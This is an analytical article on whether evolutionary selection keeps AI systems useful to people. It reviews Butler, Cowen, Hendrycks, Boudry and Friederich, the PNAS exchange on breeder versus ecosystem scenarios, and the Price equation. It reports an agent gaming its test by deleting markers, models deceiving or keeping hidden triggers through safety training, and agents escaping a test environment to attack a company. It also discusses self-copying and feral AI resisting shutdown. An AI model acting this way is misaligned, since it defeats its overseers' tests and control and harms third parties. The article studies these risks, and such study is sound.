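# Whether AI fitness stays tied to usefulness to humans

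## What fitness means for an AI system, and the claim that human choice keeps it useful

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems differ in how widely they spread. Developers release some models and shelve others. Companies build products on the models they like, and engineers reuse a successful model's data, code and methods in its successors. Some biologists, economists and AI researchers treat this process as a form of evolution by natural selection, but they disagree about where it leads. Optimists reason that an AI system spreads only if people deploy it, so the systems that serve people should keep spreading. Pessimists worry that the traits that help a system spread may diverge from those that make it good for people.

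In this debate, fitness has its biological sense. An AI system is fit if people or other machines copy it, deploy it or keep it running at a higher rate than its rivals, even if it is neither clever nor safe. Usefulness is how well a system does what the person or organization deploying it wants. Human benefit is the system's effect on the welfare of everyone it affects. The optimistic argument holds only if all three rise and fall together, which depends largely on the selector, meaning whoever or whatever decides which systems continue.

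### Variation, inheritance and differential reproduction

The evolutionary biologist Richard Lewontin reduced natural selection to three conditions, none of which requires genes or even life. The members of a population must vary, the variants must differ in how well they survive and reproduce, and offspring must resemble their parents in the traits that cause those differences.

Developers create the variation among AI systems. A company trains a large model once, at great expense, and then makes many versions by fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples such as legal documents or polite conversations. Versions also differ in the instructions they are given and the software tools they can use. Most of this variation is deliberate, whereas genetic mutation is random, but selection can act on differences from any source.

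AI systems can inherit from one another in several ways. A fine-tuned model starts from its parent's weights, the numbers adjusted in training that determine how the model behaves. A model trained from scratch shares no weights with its predecessor, but it may reuse the same data, code and training recipe. In distillation, developers train a new model on the outputs of an older one. Systems linked in any of these ways form a lineage. In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao (2026) compare this inheritance with Jean-Baptiste Lamarck's theory that organisms pass on traits they acquire during life. Lamarck was mostly wrong about animals, but an improvement that one AI model learns can pass directly to the next. This can greatly speed up adaptation. In Lo and Zhao's simulations, a population whose ill-adapted lineage closes a tenth of its distance from the ideal behaviour each generation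 recovers 99 percent of its lost growth in about 22 generations. If the lineage closes only a hundredth of the distance each generation, recovery takes 223 generations.

For AI systems, differential reproduction mostly means that some are deployed more than others. Customers pay to run copies, researchers download a model and adapt it, and developers pick one version as the starting point for the next. Fitness is relative, so a system can gain users every month and still be less fit than a rival that gains them faster. Sometimes the whole cycle takes place inside a laboratory, without customers. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, a research system that Lo and Zhao discuss, AI agents rewrite their own code, a test scores the rewritten agents, and the successful changes carry over to later generations.

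Lo and Zhao also include a table of correspondences that lists "performance" as the AI counterpart of reproductive fitness. That is a reasonable shortcut in a paper about how quickly populations adapt. Using it here would settle by definition the open question of whether the systems that reproduce most are the ones that perform well for people.

### The optimistic argument and its early forms

Set out as premises, the argument runs:

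1. An AI system spreads only if people deploy it, copy it or pay for it.
2. People deploy, copy and pay for systems that serve them.
3. Therefore the systems that serve people best spread fastest, and selection among AI systems rewards serving people.

Samuel Butler made an early version of this claim in *Darwin Among the Machines*, a letter printed by a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, in June 1863. He proposed that machines form their own kingdom, alongside plants and animals, in which "subservience to the use of man" plays the part that natural selection plays among living things. His evidence was playful but well chosen. The pocket watch descends from the bulky clocks of the thirteenth century and might one day drive clocks to extinction. The small knob under the bowl of a tobacco pipe was once broad enough to keep the heat off the table, but had shrunk into something like a vestigial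 organ. Butler thought such leftovers were rarer in machines than in animals because human selection works more promptly than nature does. Later optimists tend to leave out his caution that people make mistakes in selecting, whereas nature in the long run does not.

Butler expected machines to become the superior race but to treat people kindly, as people treat horses and dogs, because machines would depend on humans for feeding, repair and above all reproduction. This dependence would be complete only until machines developed reproductive organs of their own, which he considered a remote prospect. But he also observed that more and more people spend their lives tending machines, and he closed the letter with a mock-solemn call to destroy every machine. So Butler accepted something close to both premises and still ended in alarm, because he thought useful machines would multiply and their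 users would become their attendants.

The economist Tyler Cowen gave the argument its modern form in 2023. Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, had argued that natural selection probably favours AIs over humans. Cowen replied in a Marginal Revolution blog post, *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?*, which asked for a formal model in place of verbal argument. He wanted the model to include two facts. The first is that humans will "reproduce and recommend those AIs that please them", as they already did in preferring GPT-4 to GPT-3.5. The second is that humans can offer AIs principal-agent contracts, in which the agent's reward depends on results. Under such a contract, a risk-neutral AI might work as well as its owner could wish, while a risk-averse one would shirk somewhat. If AIs shirked altogether, people might stop investing in them, which would also be a form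 of selection.

Cowen hedged more than people who repeat the argument usually do. He said AIs will evolve to please people "at least for a while", and granted that what this means over time is unclear. The verb "please" also matters, because a model of what pleases people doesn't fully capture what benefits them, though the two overlap a good deal.

*Some Thoughts on AI Stimulated by Michael Wooldridge's Book*, a 2022 essay, defends the premise that AI systems spread only through people. It holds that computers cannot evolve to succeed humans unless they learn to replicate completely without human intervention. That may be right about succession, but it gives little assurance about harm, because people can spread harmful things efficiently, as farmers have done by planting tobacco around the world.

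The argument also has not shown that AI systems that need people gain by helping them. Suppose every AI system needs human money to run. A system then has to be worth paying for, but nothing so far implies that the more helpful of two systems that meet this requirement will grow faster. In *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI*, Lo and Zhao (2026) argue against Butler that a lineage may depend on human resources and gain no advantage over its rivals from helping. The argument needs helpfulness to affect growth, and that depends entirely on the premise that people choose what serves them.

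### Deployer, user and everyone affected

"People" in that premise covers at least three groups: those who deploy a system, those who use it, and others it affects. When a company buys software to screen job applications, the company is the deployer, and it wants to fill posts cheaply. Its recruiters are the users, and they like short lists that are easy to defend to a manager. The applicants are neither, although the software affects them most. Software that wrongly rejects a fifth of the good candidates can still be useful to the company and satisfy its recruiters while doing considerable damage to applicants who never learn that it exists.

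The three groups also differ in how much power they have over which software is selected. The company decides whether to renew the contract. The recruiters can complain or quietly stop using the tool, and the company may listen. The applicants have no say in the purchase, and their interests affect the decision only indirectly, through a discrimination lawsuit, a regulator, a newspaper story or a manager's conscience. These indirect routes sometimes work well, but they take time and require somebody to notice the harm and trace it to the software.

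In other cases the groups coincide. Someone who runs a translation program on her own laptop to read a menu is the deployer, the user and nearly the only person affected, and she will know within the hour if it served her badly. The optimistic argument is most convincing in cases like this, which include much everyday use of AI. Her choice is a good guide because she pays, bears the consequences and finds out quickly. Any of these conditions can be missing in other cases, so the general claim doesn't follow.

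### Why benefit needs a definition of its own

A defender of the argument can define what serves people as whatever they choose. The claim that people deploy what serves them then means only that people deploy what they deploy, which would be true even if every popular system made its users miserable. Critics of Darwin used to complain that "survival of the fittest" was circular in the same way. Biologists answer by describing what makes an organism fit, such as sharper eyesight or a thicker coat, without referring to which organisms survived.

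An investigator also has to say beforehand what would count as people being better or worse off, and then check whether the systems that spread are the ones that score well on those measures. Possible measures include health, income, the accuracy of people's beliefs, losses to third parties, and whether users endorse their own choice a year later. In *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, Harris (2026) follows this rule by keeping human utility separate from the fitness that humans assign.

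The best objection comes from economics. Economists commonly infer what people want from what they choose, because outsiders who claim to know other people's interests better than those people do have a poor record. A measure of welfare that ignores choice invites paternalism. This supports treating choice as evidence of benefit, but the strength of that evidence varies. A customer's tenth purchase of the same bread is strong evidence that the bread benefits the customer, while a purchasing department's choice of software that acts on strangers is weak evidence that it benefits those strangers. No measure of welfare will satisfy everyone, and disagreements about the measure will carry over into disagreements about whether AI is serving people. That is a smaller problem than relying on a claim that no observation could contradict.

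### The Price equation

With benefit and fitness defined separately, evolutionary theory has an exact way to connect them. George Price, who had worked as a chemist and a science journalist before he took up evolutionary theory in London, derived an equation for how the average of any characteristic changes from one generation to the next. Write z for the benefit of a variant and w for its relative fitness, meaning its growth divided by the average growth of the population, so that w averages one. Then

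**Δz̄ = Cov(w, z) + E(w Δz)**

The left side is the change in average benefit over one round. The selection term is the covariance of relative fitness with benefit. It is positive when variants that spread faster than average also tend to be more beneficial than average, and negative when they tend to be less beneficial. The last term, the transmission term, is the average change in benefit from each variant to its descendants, with more weight on variants that leave more descendants.

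The derivation starts with a variant that holds a share q of the population now and will hold a share qw in the next round, when its benefit will be z + Δz. The new average benefit is the sum of qw(z + Δz) over all variants. The change in the average is this sum minus the old average, the sum of qz. Because w averages one, the part of the change without Δz is the covariance of w and z, and the rest is the transmission term.

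Gardner (2020), in *Price's equation made clear*, stresses that the equation is an identity. It follows from definitions and predicts nothing without a theory of what determines w. Critics have compared it to a footballer explaining that his team will win by scoring more goals than the other side. Gardner accepts the comparison and replies that a child learning the game needs to know precisely that. In the argument about AI, the equation lets us state the claim that selection rewards serving people as Cov(w, z) being positive. Decoupling means that this covariance is no longer positive.

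Price also showed that the covariance equals the slope of fitness on benefit multiplied by the variance in benefit. Selection can therefore fail to increase benefit for two reasons. Buyers may not respond to benefit, so the slope is flat. Or the available systems may all be about equally good or bad for people, so the variance is close to zero and even conscientious buyers can't choose a much better one.

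Anyone who applies the equation must also decide what counts as one variant and which variants compete. Gardner calls these the unit and the arena of selection. The unit might be a single release or a whole lineage. The arena might be one company's candidate models or every assistant on the market, and the covariance can be positive in one arena and negative in the other.

An invented example shows how voluntary choices can lower average benefit. Three variants, A, B and C, start equally common. The last column adds up gains and losses across people, which is a moral simplification but keeps the arithmetic easy.

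| Variant | Fitness | Share before | Share after | Worth to deployers | Worth to users | Worth to everyone else | Total benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 33.3% | 28.6% | 2 | 3 | 0 | 5 |
| B | 1.1 | 33.3% | 31.4% | 3 | 3 | 0 | 6 |
| C | 1.4 | 33.3% | 40.0% | 6 | 4 | −8 | 2 |

Average benefit starts at (5 + 6 + 2) / 3, or 4.33. Average fitness is 1.167, so the relative fitnesses are 0.857, 0.943 and 1.2. After one round, average benefit is 0.286 × 5 + 0.314 × 6 + 0.4 × 2, or 4.11. No variant changes internally, so the transmission term is zero and the covariance accounts for the whole fall of 0.22. If fitnesses stay the same, average benefit drops to 3.88 after two rounds and about 2.41 after ten, approaching 2, the benefit of C.

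Nobody in this example was forced or deceived, and both the deployers who switched to C and their users were better off. Because covariances add, the change in average worth can be split by group. Average worth rises from 3.67 to 3.91 for deployers and from 3.33 to 3.40 for users, but falls from −2.67 to −3.20 for everyone else. An observer who surveyed only customers would report steady improvement, as would one who compared only A with B, because B is both fitter and more beneficial than A.

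Average benefit can fall even if C isn't disastrous. With A and B unchanged, selection raises the average only if C's benefit is more than about 5.3. If C's benefit is 5, the same as A's, the average still falls slightly because C takes share from B as well as from A.

If C's developers improve it between rounds, the improvement enters through the transmission term. C will hold 40 percent of the population, so raising its benefit by about 0.55 would cancel the loss. A ban or a tax on C would work through the other term, by cutting its fitness. Changes between rounds can also reduce benefit, as when a company wins customers with a good product and then lowers its quality.

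### Three routes to decoupling

Fitness can become less tied to usefulness when developers select for engagement, meaning measured use such as clicks, time spent, replies and return visits. Engagement is easier to measure than benefit, so developers are tempted to keep whichever version scores highest on it. Humans still decide what to deploy, but fitness then depends on engagement, which weakens the premise that they deploy what serves them. Average benefit rises only to the extent that engaging versions are also good ones. *The sterile society*, a 2026 article, describes a loop in which the frequently clicked links and widely shared posts of one cycle become the raw material of the next. It also claims that AI tools update their own criteria of success. That seems too strong, because engineers usually set the criterion and the system gets better at meeting it.

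In *Adapting the Process of Adaptation*, Lo and Zhao prove that when the target of evaluation is wrong, generating and testing more variants only speeds up convergence on the wrong behaviour. They give an example from the Darwin Gödel Machine, where one agent earned a perfect score on a test for false claims of having used a software tool by deleting the markers that the test relied on. In their model, a population can recover because a better-adapted lineage eventually outgrows the misdirected one, but recovery is slowest when the error is small. Halving the distance between the false target and the true one cuts the better lineage's growth advantage to roughly a quarter, so the correction takes about four times as long. The population recovers this way only if reproduction depends on real outcomes. If it depends on an engagement score instead, the better lineage has no such advantage.

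A second route is autonomous resource acquisition. If an AI agent earned money, rented servers and started further copies of itself, the premise that systems spread only when people deploy them would no longer hold, because no person would have to approve each new copy. Human choice would still play some part, since the money has to come from someone, but the agent could get it through fraud as well as through an honest service.

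The third is the weakening of human leverage, the ability of people to reward AI systems, deprive them of resources or stop them through money, labour, law or physical control. In the Price equation, the slope of fitness on benefit flattens, which means that harming people no longer reduces a system's fitness, because those people have nothing left to withhold. This can happen even if AI systems own no money. A company or government that no longer needs its workers or taxpayers could freely choose to keep deploying AI systems that are useful to it, while the rest of the population loses the means to object.

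## Domesticated animals and the claim that AI is bred the same way

People have decided for thousands of years which dogs, cattle and cereals reproduce, and the resulting animals and plants generally suit them. Domestication is therefore the closest precedent for the idea that human choice will keep AI systems useful. Hendrycks thinks competition will override what the breeders of AI want. Two philosophers reply that breeding already explains why AI systems are so docile, and three researchers in evolutionary biology and AI respond to them that the breeders could soon lose control.

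### Competition among the people who choose

In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (2023), the paper that prompted Cowen's reply, Hendrycks argues that natural selection may become a dominant force in AI development, because competition weakens the effect of safety measures, and that natural selection tends to produce selfish behaviour. If both claims are true, the most influential AI agents will probably be selfish. Hendrycks allows that some developers may build AIs that care about people, but he expects less scrupulous AIs from other developers to outcompete them.

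He illustrates the process with an invented story. Companies give AI agents goals, such as planning a marketing campaign, and constraints, such as obeying the law. A less responsible company weakens the constraint to "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent has every option a law-abiding agent has, plus some illegal ones, so over many tasks it will tend to do better, even if it rarely breaks a law. Other companies copy it. Meanwhile, managers who once checked every output stop after months without a mistake, because checking costs money and their rivals have stopped too. Companies and armies keep the agents that win, and so, without intending to, they breed agents that take over human roles, mislead people when it helps them succeed, and accumulate influence.

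How much the lawbreaking agent gains depends on how often the authorities catch it and how they punish it. Hendrycks accounts for this by describing an agent that risks getting caught only if the fines don't exceed the profits. His forecast therefore depends partly on law enforcement, which varies widely between industries and countries.

In an appendix, Hendrycks answers the objection that humans do the selecting and can breed the selfishness out. He argues that training can't remove every kind of deception, because an agent that understands its situation can change its behaviour when it is tested. A developer who does remove selfish traits may end up with a less competitive product, while others keep selling selfish ones. Once people depend on an agent, it may be too late to select against it, just as nobody can now shut down the internet and design a more secure one from scratch. Anyone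 who still thinks natural selection is negligible has to show that AI will adapt slowly, that there will be few different agents, and that they won't compete much.

Hendrycks then drops the distinction between artificial and natural selection. A firm under competitive pressure picks the AI that keeps it in business, whatever its managers would prefer, so he counts nearly all industrial AI development as natural selection. He is right that managers may have no real choice. But calling the process natural selection doesn't establish which traits it favors. Competition rewards whatever customers, courts and regulators make profitable, and that isn't always ruthlessness.

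He also uses "selfish" in an unusual sense, which causes problems later. An AI counts as selfish if its behavior helps spread its information, whether or not it intends anything. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), a follow-up that draws heavily on the first paper, describes selfish traits as those that expand AIs' influence at the expense of humans. By this standard, an AI that automates a job and leaves people unemployed has behaved selfishly, even if it doesn't know what a human is. So has an AI that helps engineers build more capable successors that happen to be harder to understand.

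### Foresight and Darwinian spaces

In *The Selfish Machine?*, the philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich accept that AI development meets Lewontin's three conditions. They argue that we can't infer much from this about the traits that will result, because populations that meet the conditions can evolve in very different ways.

They describe the differences using an idea from the philosopher of biology Peter Godfrey-Smith. His "Darwinian spaces" arrange populations along several dimensions, according to how closely they resemble the clearest cases of evolution by natural selection. One dimension is how faithfully parents' traits pass to offspring. Another is how smooth the fitness landscape is, meaning whether small changes in a trait make small differences to success. A third is how far success depends on an individual's own features rather than luck. Most animals and plants score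 high on all three. Slime moulds, which have no clear divide between generations, are a marginal case, and so are empires, which grow at different rates without clearly reproducing.

Boudry and Friederich place AI some way from the clear cases. Companies borrow methods from each other, so AI's lines of descent are tangled, while those of most animals branch like a tree. Engineers also make large jumps, sometimes designing a system from scratch, whereas biological evolution mostly proceeds by small steps. Most important, in their view, intelligent agents direct the process. Engineers have some idea which changes will work, and people then decide which results to keep. Deciding what to keep matters more, because a selector with foresight can get what she wants even from random variation.

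The argument about tangled descent seems weak. Bacteria often swap genes across lineages, as the two philosophers acknowledge, and this helps them become resistant to antibiotics. Large jumps don't make selection less likely to produce harmful traits either, so the case depends on foresight.

Boudry and Friederich accuse Hendrycks of shifting between two meanings of natural selection. They say he shows that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, which deliberate breeding also meets, but then draws conclusions about selfishness that hold only for blind selection. Dogs are their counterexample. Owners often kill dogs that attack people or keep those dogs from breeding, and many breeds have become meek and obedient as a result.

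Biologists commonly call an animal domesticated if humans control its reproduction, and feral if it escapes and regains that control. The AI systems that Boudry and Friederich discuss are domesticated by this criterion. GPT-4, for example, did not produce GPT-5 by copying itself and competing in the wild. Boudry and Friederich quote the computer scientist Pedro Domingos, who makes the optimistic argument with breeding as the mechanism. He expects systems that serve us even slightly better than others to multiply generation after generation.

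But they add that "domesticated" doesn't mean "safe". People have bred some dogs to fight, and an army that selects AI systems for killing efficiently would be domesticating them too. They write that in domesticated evolution "everything depends on the desires of the breeders". This makes their paper much weaker support for the optimistic argument, because an army's drone can be domesticated and very useful to the army while being lethal to people who had no part in breeding it.

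Their reply to Hendrycks on competition draws on aviation and nuclear power. Flying has become much safer even though airlines compete hard, because passengers care about safety, regulators enforce it and an airline that neglects it can go bankrupt. They cite Pan Am, whose security failures before the 1988 Lockerbie bombing led to costly settlements that contributed to its bankruptcy. Nuclear reactors also became safer, although early critics had expected competition to erode standards.

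These examples show that competition needn't favour danger, but they are unusually favourable cases. A plane crash kills the airline's own customers, the press reports it, and investigators can usually find the cause. A pricing program or a hiring tool may harm people who aren't the vendor's customers, and the harm may go unnoticed. Boudry and Friederich acknowledge that AI is harder to regulate than aeroplanes, because it has so many uses that nobody can list its failures in advance and because its makers often can't explain how it works. They argue that neither problem makes selection blind, so neither gives selfishness an advantage. That answers Hendrycks on selfishness but leaves open whether the systems that win will be good for people.

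Boudry and Friederich agree with him about feral AI. If AI systems copied themselves without supervision and competed for computing time and money over many generations, they would probably evolve a drive to survive and would resist being switched off. Boudry and Friederich add that AI outside human control need not evolve blindly, since an intelligent system might plan its own successors. This is not especially reassuring, because the system would then be the breeder, and what its successors were like would depend on its goals.

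### What breeding has done in practice

Foresight is less common in real domestication than the argument requires. As *Human domestication and the roles of human agency in human evolution* recounts, Darwin distinguished methodical selection, in which a breeder aims at a preconceived result, from unconscious selection, in which people keep the individuals they prize most and destroy the worst. Unconscious selection also transforms a breed, "slowly, though surely", without anyone planning it. A company that keeps whichever model customers liked best last month is doing something close to unconscious selection. It gets more of the traits customers liked, along with any other traits those models happen to have.

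Deliberate selection for docility can work quickly. In 1959 the Soviet geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began breeding silver foxes from fur farms for tameness, and within ten generations some of the pups were wagging their tails and whining for human attention. Popular accounts add that tameness brought floppy ears and patchy coats, traits grouped under the name domestication syndrome. Lord, Larson and colleagues (2025), in *A universally applicable definition for domestication*, note that numerous studies question whether the syndrome exists. Selecting an AI system for one agreeable trait therefore may not produce others.

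Breeders have also caused harm they didn't intend or didn't mind. People who liked flat faces created bulldogs and pugs that often struggle to breathe. Boudry and Friederich mention potato varieties that turned poisonous. One was Lenape, which American breeders released in 1967 because it made excellent crisps. They withdrew it about three years later because its tubers contained too much of a natural toxin. The breeders fully controlled its reproduction throughout, but consumers were protected because somebody tested for the toxin and growers could stop planting the variety.

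In many cases nobody was breeding anything at first. Rice farming attracted red junglefowl, the ancestors of chickens, and according to Lord and colleagues, people didn't eat the birds until more than 500 years later. Archaeological measurements suggest that large cereal grains arose from competition between seedlings in cultivated ground, not from selection for higher yields. Lord and colleagues therefore reject the division between artificial and natural selection, as Hendrycks does, though for a different reason. They define domestication as evolution in response to an environment that humans have created, and they call a population domestic if it can't sustain itself anywhere else. House sparrows count as domestic on this definition, although no one set out to breed them.

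Human control of reproduction is the exception even among familiar animals. Between 76 and 83 percent of the world's dogs live outside direct human control. Free-living dogs, cats, pigs and goats thrive in many places despite intensive efforts to cull or sterilize them. Free-living pigs cause an estimated $800 million of damage a year in the United States.

Such animals often remain dependent on people. About 98 percent of house cats, owned or not, belong to populations that need human surroundings. In one study, cameras recorded for 4,000 nights in a Mediterranean forest dotted with farms and detected cats only at farms still in use. The cats that people took to Australia are among the exceptions. A reader commenting on one of Boudry's later essays observed that feral dogs also keep much of the temperament their ancestors were bred for, and still wag their tails and lick people. A runaway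 AI system might likewise start out with the behavior its developers trained into it, and it would certainly need electricity and servers. But needing a farm doesn't make a stray cat obey the farmer, which illustrates Lo and Zhao's point that a lineage can depend on human resources without gaining anything by helping.

It is also hard to establish whether domestication has benefited humans. Humans, livestock and pets now make up 94 percent of the mass of all mammals, so the animals have certainly spread. But farming fed people more carbohydrate, which damaged their teeth and led to vitamin and mineral deficiencies, and livestock gave them new diseases. Measles most likely came from rinderpest, a cattle virus, and infected nearly every child until vaccines arrived. Lord and colleagues conclude that a benefit such as a larger food supply may not amount to a net gain for humans. They are discussing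 reproductive fitness, and a measure of welfare would also include things like the pleasure of a dog's company. Still, people can't easily say how much they have gained from thousands of years of choosing livestock, which is a reason to be less confident that they will notice the net effect of an AI system within a product cycle.

### The exchange in *PNAS*

*Evolvable AI*, published in *PNAS* in April 2026, is the most detailed criticism of the comparison with breeding. Viktor Müller, who studies the evolution of viruses, AI researcher Luc Steels and theoretical biologist Eörs Szathmáry warn in it of AI systems whose components, learning rules and conditions of deployment can themselves undergo Darwinian evolution. They distinguish breeder scenarios, in which humans set the criteria and control reproduction, from ecosystem scenarios, in which selection arises in an open environment that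 no human controls. An early example of an ecosystem scenario is Tierra, a simulation in which small programs copy themselves and compete for memory and processing time.

Boudry answered in May, in Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) and in a parallel essay on his own site, *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*. *PNAS* later published a condensed version as a commentary, "Domesticated, not feral", with a reply from the three authors. Both sides regard uncontrolled evolution as dangerous, but they disagree about how close it is and whether breeding offers much protection in the meantime.

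Müller and colleagues' main objection is that animal breeders selected for traits that had no bearing on human control, such as the colour of fur or the taste of milk. Developers select AI systems for cognitive capacity, and humans control other species because theirs is superior. Each round of successful breeding would then shrink the breeders' advantage. Müller and colleagues overlook the dogs and foxes that people bred for tameness. A press release from co-author Szathmáry's institute, the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research, comes close to admitting this. *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge* says that breeding has made domestic animals more controllable. The contrast with AI still holds, however, because nobody has yet bred an animal more intelligent than humans, as the blog The NESS (2026) remarked about the paper.

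Boudry replies that greater ability doesn't bring a wish to escape. Programmers have selected chess programs for strength over decades, and they now far outclass every grandmaster but are no harder to control. He thinks a desire for self-preservation or dominance has to come from a programmer or from thousands of generations of blind selection.

Chess programs refute the claim that skill as such produces ambition, but they are a poor guide to AI agents. In *The Selfish Machine?*, Boudry and Friederich describe a chess program's goal as narrow and short-sighted, and note that the program has no conception of what it is or how it affects the world. They also say that many people expect developers to have strong incentives to build systems with such a conception, because those systems will be more powerful. An agent that writes software, handles passwords and knows it is being tested differs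 from a chess program in just the respects that affect control. Readers responding to Boudry's later essay, *What Does AI Want?*, pointed to a real case from July 2026, when agents running on OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The attack can be explained without an evolved desire for freedom, which fits Boudry's view of motives, but it undermines the reassurance he draws from chess.

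The two sides also disagree about the Darwin Gödel Machine, the research system whose agents rewrite their own code. The improved agents are better at writing further modifications, which Müller and colleagues see as "edging closer" to an ecosystem. Boudry considers the system a breeding programme because humans chose the tests, SWE-bench (bugs to fix) and Polyglot (coding problems), and an agent's chance of becoming a parent depends largely on its score.

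Boudry is right about who set the tests, but a breeder who sets a test gets whatever passes it. In this system, that included the agent that cheated by deleting its test's markers. The agent was domesticated in Boudry's sense, since people still controlled its reproduction, yet it evolved a trait its makers didn't want. Whether fitness tracks usefulness therefore depends at least as much on the quality of the test as on who wrote it.

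### Many breeders and later buyers

Müller and colleagues also object that Boudry and Friederich assume centralized control. Some developers let anyone download their models' weights, so users, hobbyists and competitors can cheaply copy and modify the models, each with their own idea of a good result. Müller and colleagues think this resembles ecology more than husbandry.

Boudry answers that domestication usually worked this way. Medieval farmers and dog owners made thousands of separate, often unconscious decisions without a central breeding programme. He adds that AI systems are less likely to all converge on one type, such as the selfish and dominating one, if their breeders vary, since people have bred dogs in many directions.

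The first part of this answer weakens his earlier argument that foresight separates breeding from blind selection. If many historical breeders chose without foresight, and most dogs today choose their own mates, then the precedent includes a good deal of evolution that nobody guided. The second part depends on what the breeders want. Dog breeds diverged because shepherds, hunters and ladies at court wanted different animals. Hendrycks expects competition to make AI users want much the same thing, an agent that acts quickly and profitably with little supervision. If he is right, a thousand independent buyers could push AI systems in one direction as firmly as a single breeder. Nobody in the exchange offers data on this, although it would be fairly easy to study, for instance by comparing how often people download different modified versions of open models.

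A further objection is that selection happens at several stages. A developer may select for docility, but platforms that build on its model may select for engagement or for getting past content filters, criminals may select for the ability to attack, and markets may favor products that reach customers before their rivals. Each later stage can bring back traits that the developer bred out.

Boudry concedes the facts but denies that this is blind selection, because people at every stage choose traits they value. Where the results cause social harm, he compares them to cigarettes, which tobacco companies designed to be as appealing and addictive as possible. He attributes the harm to the profit motive, not to evolution in the wild. This defends his claim about selfishness well enough, but it gives up most of what an optimist would want from the comparison with breeding. Cigarettes cause harm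 even though their breeders and manufacturers had full control of the product, knew what they were selecting for and sold it to willing customers.

### Deception, precaution and what testers can see

In *Reply to Boudry* (2 July 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry begin with the precautionary principle of the 1992 Rio Declaration, which holds that a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage. Since some experts think AI could bring about the collapse of society, they argue, the only acceptable course is to act on the worst outcome within the range of expert opinion. In *What Does AI Want?* Boudry objects that caution can also harm people. He cites opposition to nuclear power, which prolonged air pollution from fossil fuels, and to Golden Rice, a crop modified to prevent vitamin A deficiency. He accepts that a narrower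 principle, reserved for irreversible catastrophes, might apply to AI, and he supports a ban on releasing self-replicating agents. The two sides therefore disagree less about practical measures than their argument about principles suggests.

The reply's best technical point is that as AI systems grow more complex, their evaluators will have to judge them "phenotypically", by their behaviour rather than their inner workings, and behavioural tests can easily miss a rare catastrophic failure. Boudry answers that dog breeders worked this way for millennia without knowing any genetics. That is true, but the Lenape potato shows how the method can go wrong. A breeder who judges by results learns of a hidden flaw only when it appears. For a potato, this may mean some sick consumers and a withdrawn variety. Whether it is acceptable for AI depends on how much harm the first visible failure does and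 whether anyone can still withdraw the system afterwards, and dog breeding gives no basis for estimating either.

Deception makes behavioural testing harder still. In their original paper, Müller and colleagues cited models that already show skill at deception and hidden triggers that persist through safety training. In their reply, they add that deception gives AI systems leverage over humans, whether it evolved or came from training. Boudry thinks such models only appear to deceive, because language models learn to continue text written by people. A model placed in a story about a rogue AI will write what a rogue AI would write, just as it will declare love in a romance. Developers also retrain models caught deceiving, so the trait reduces fitness.

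The second of these claims holds only for deception that developers detect. If they retrain every model they catch deceiving and release the rest, they select for both honesty and concealment, and the balance depends on how good their tests are. In terms of the Price equation, release covaries with apparent honesty. Researchers can measure how closely apparent honesty matches real honesty, for example by planting a deceptive habit in a model and seeing how often the usual tests find it.

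More fundamentally, Boudry argues that deception requires a party with something to gain. A moth's camouflage benefits the genes that produce it, because more copies of them survive. He says a deployed language model gains nothing comparable, because its future spread doesn't depend on whether it fools anyone. He cites Eric Drexler, an engineer who has written an essay on AI and evolution. Drexler observes that selection in machine learning acts on parameters, architectures and training procedures, and that no whole system faces pressure to survive. Modern AI products are also often loose assemblies of models that run for one task and then shut down, leaving no lasting entity that could have interests.

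Drexler's observation is a good reason to doubt that current systems have a survival instinct, but it gives less support to Boudry's claim about spread. Individual moths die too, and evolution acts on moths because their genes persist. If developers keep the parameters and training methods of models that users or testers rated highly, a habit of misleading those people can spread along the lineage, even though no single model benefits from it or intends it. By Boudry's account, a feedback loop of differential replication is enough to give a gene "interests" without conscious intention. Here the loop depends on human choices, so he would still call it domestication.

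### Ferality

Boudry expects some AI systems to go feral eventually, by accident or because someone releases them. He agrees with Müller and colleagues that they would be hard to eradicate, because every imperfect attempt at control selects for systems that can evade it, as antibiotics select for resistant bacteria. He doubts that this would be a catastrophe, since decades of competition between computer viruses and antivirus software have produced no permanent winner, and parasites rarely exterminate their hosts. He also expects docile AIs to hunt the feral ones. In a footnote he admits an exception to the general pattern, the large animals that early humans drove to extinction, but he argues that those animals faced a uniquely intelligent species, whereas feral AIs would have to compete with domesticated ones. That reply assumes the point in dispute, that domesticated AIs would be at least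 as capable as feral ones and would stay loyal.

The reply in *PNAS* treats ferality as a nearer possibility. It cites experiments in which AI systems copied themselves without explicit instructions, or exploited weaknesses in other computers to copy themselves without permission. It says this behavior isn't yet a result of evolution but could allow uncontrolled evolution to begin. Boudry had objected to the researchers' talk of a possible "Wuhan moment", arguing that the virus behind COVID-19 had a very long history of selection in wild animals and AI has none. They answered that he had misread the comparison, which was about dangers that people know of beforehand and fail to regulate.

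Neither side says how much self-copying, variation and independence would turn a breeder scenario into an ecosystem. In *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds*, a letter published eight days after the reply, Rana and Singh (2026) argue that regulators can't use the distinction without measurable thresholds. They propose an "evolvability risk assessment" that would cover the whole system of agents around a model as well as the model itself. Without something like this, each side can interpret the same experiment as an example of its own scenario, as both did with the Darwin Gödel Machine.

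### Facts and the word "selfish"

Part of the disagreement is over what "selfish" means. Boudry and Friederich call an AI system selfish if its own continued existence is among its unconditional goals, whatever its designers want. Hendrycks calls it selfish if its traits spread at human expense. A program that puts clerks out of work is selfish by Hendrycks's definition but not by Boudry and Friederich's. Müller and colleagues lean towards Hendrycks's usage when they ask who was controlling whom as people bred sugar beet for more sugar and cannabis for more THC, its main intoxicant. Boudry calls such talk redundant because human tastes already explain the plants' traits. He and Friederich write that one could say a spaniel's genes manipulate people by making it cute, but that this adds nothing to the fact that people like cute dogs.

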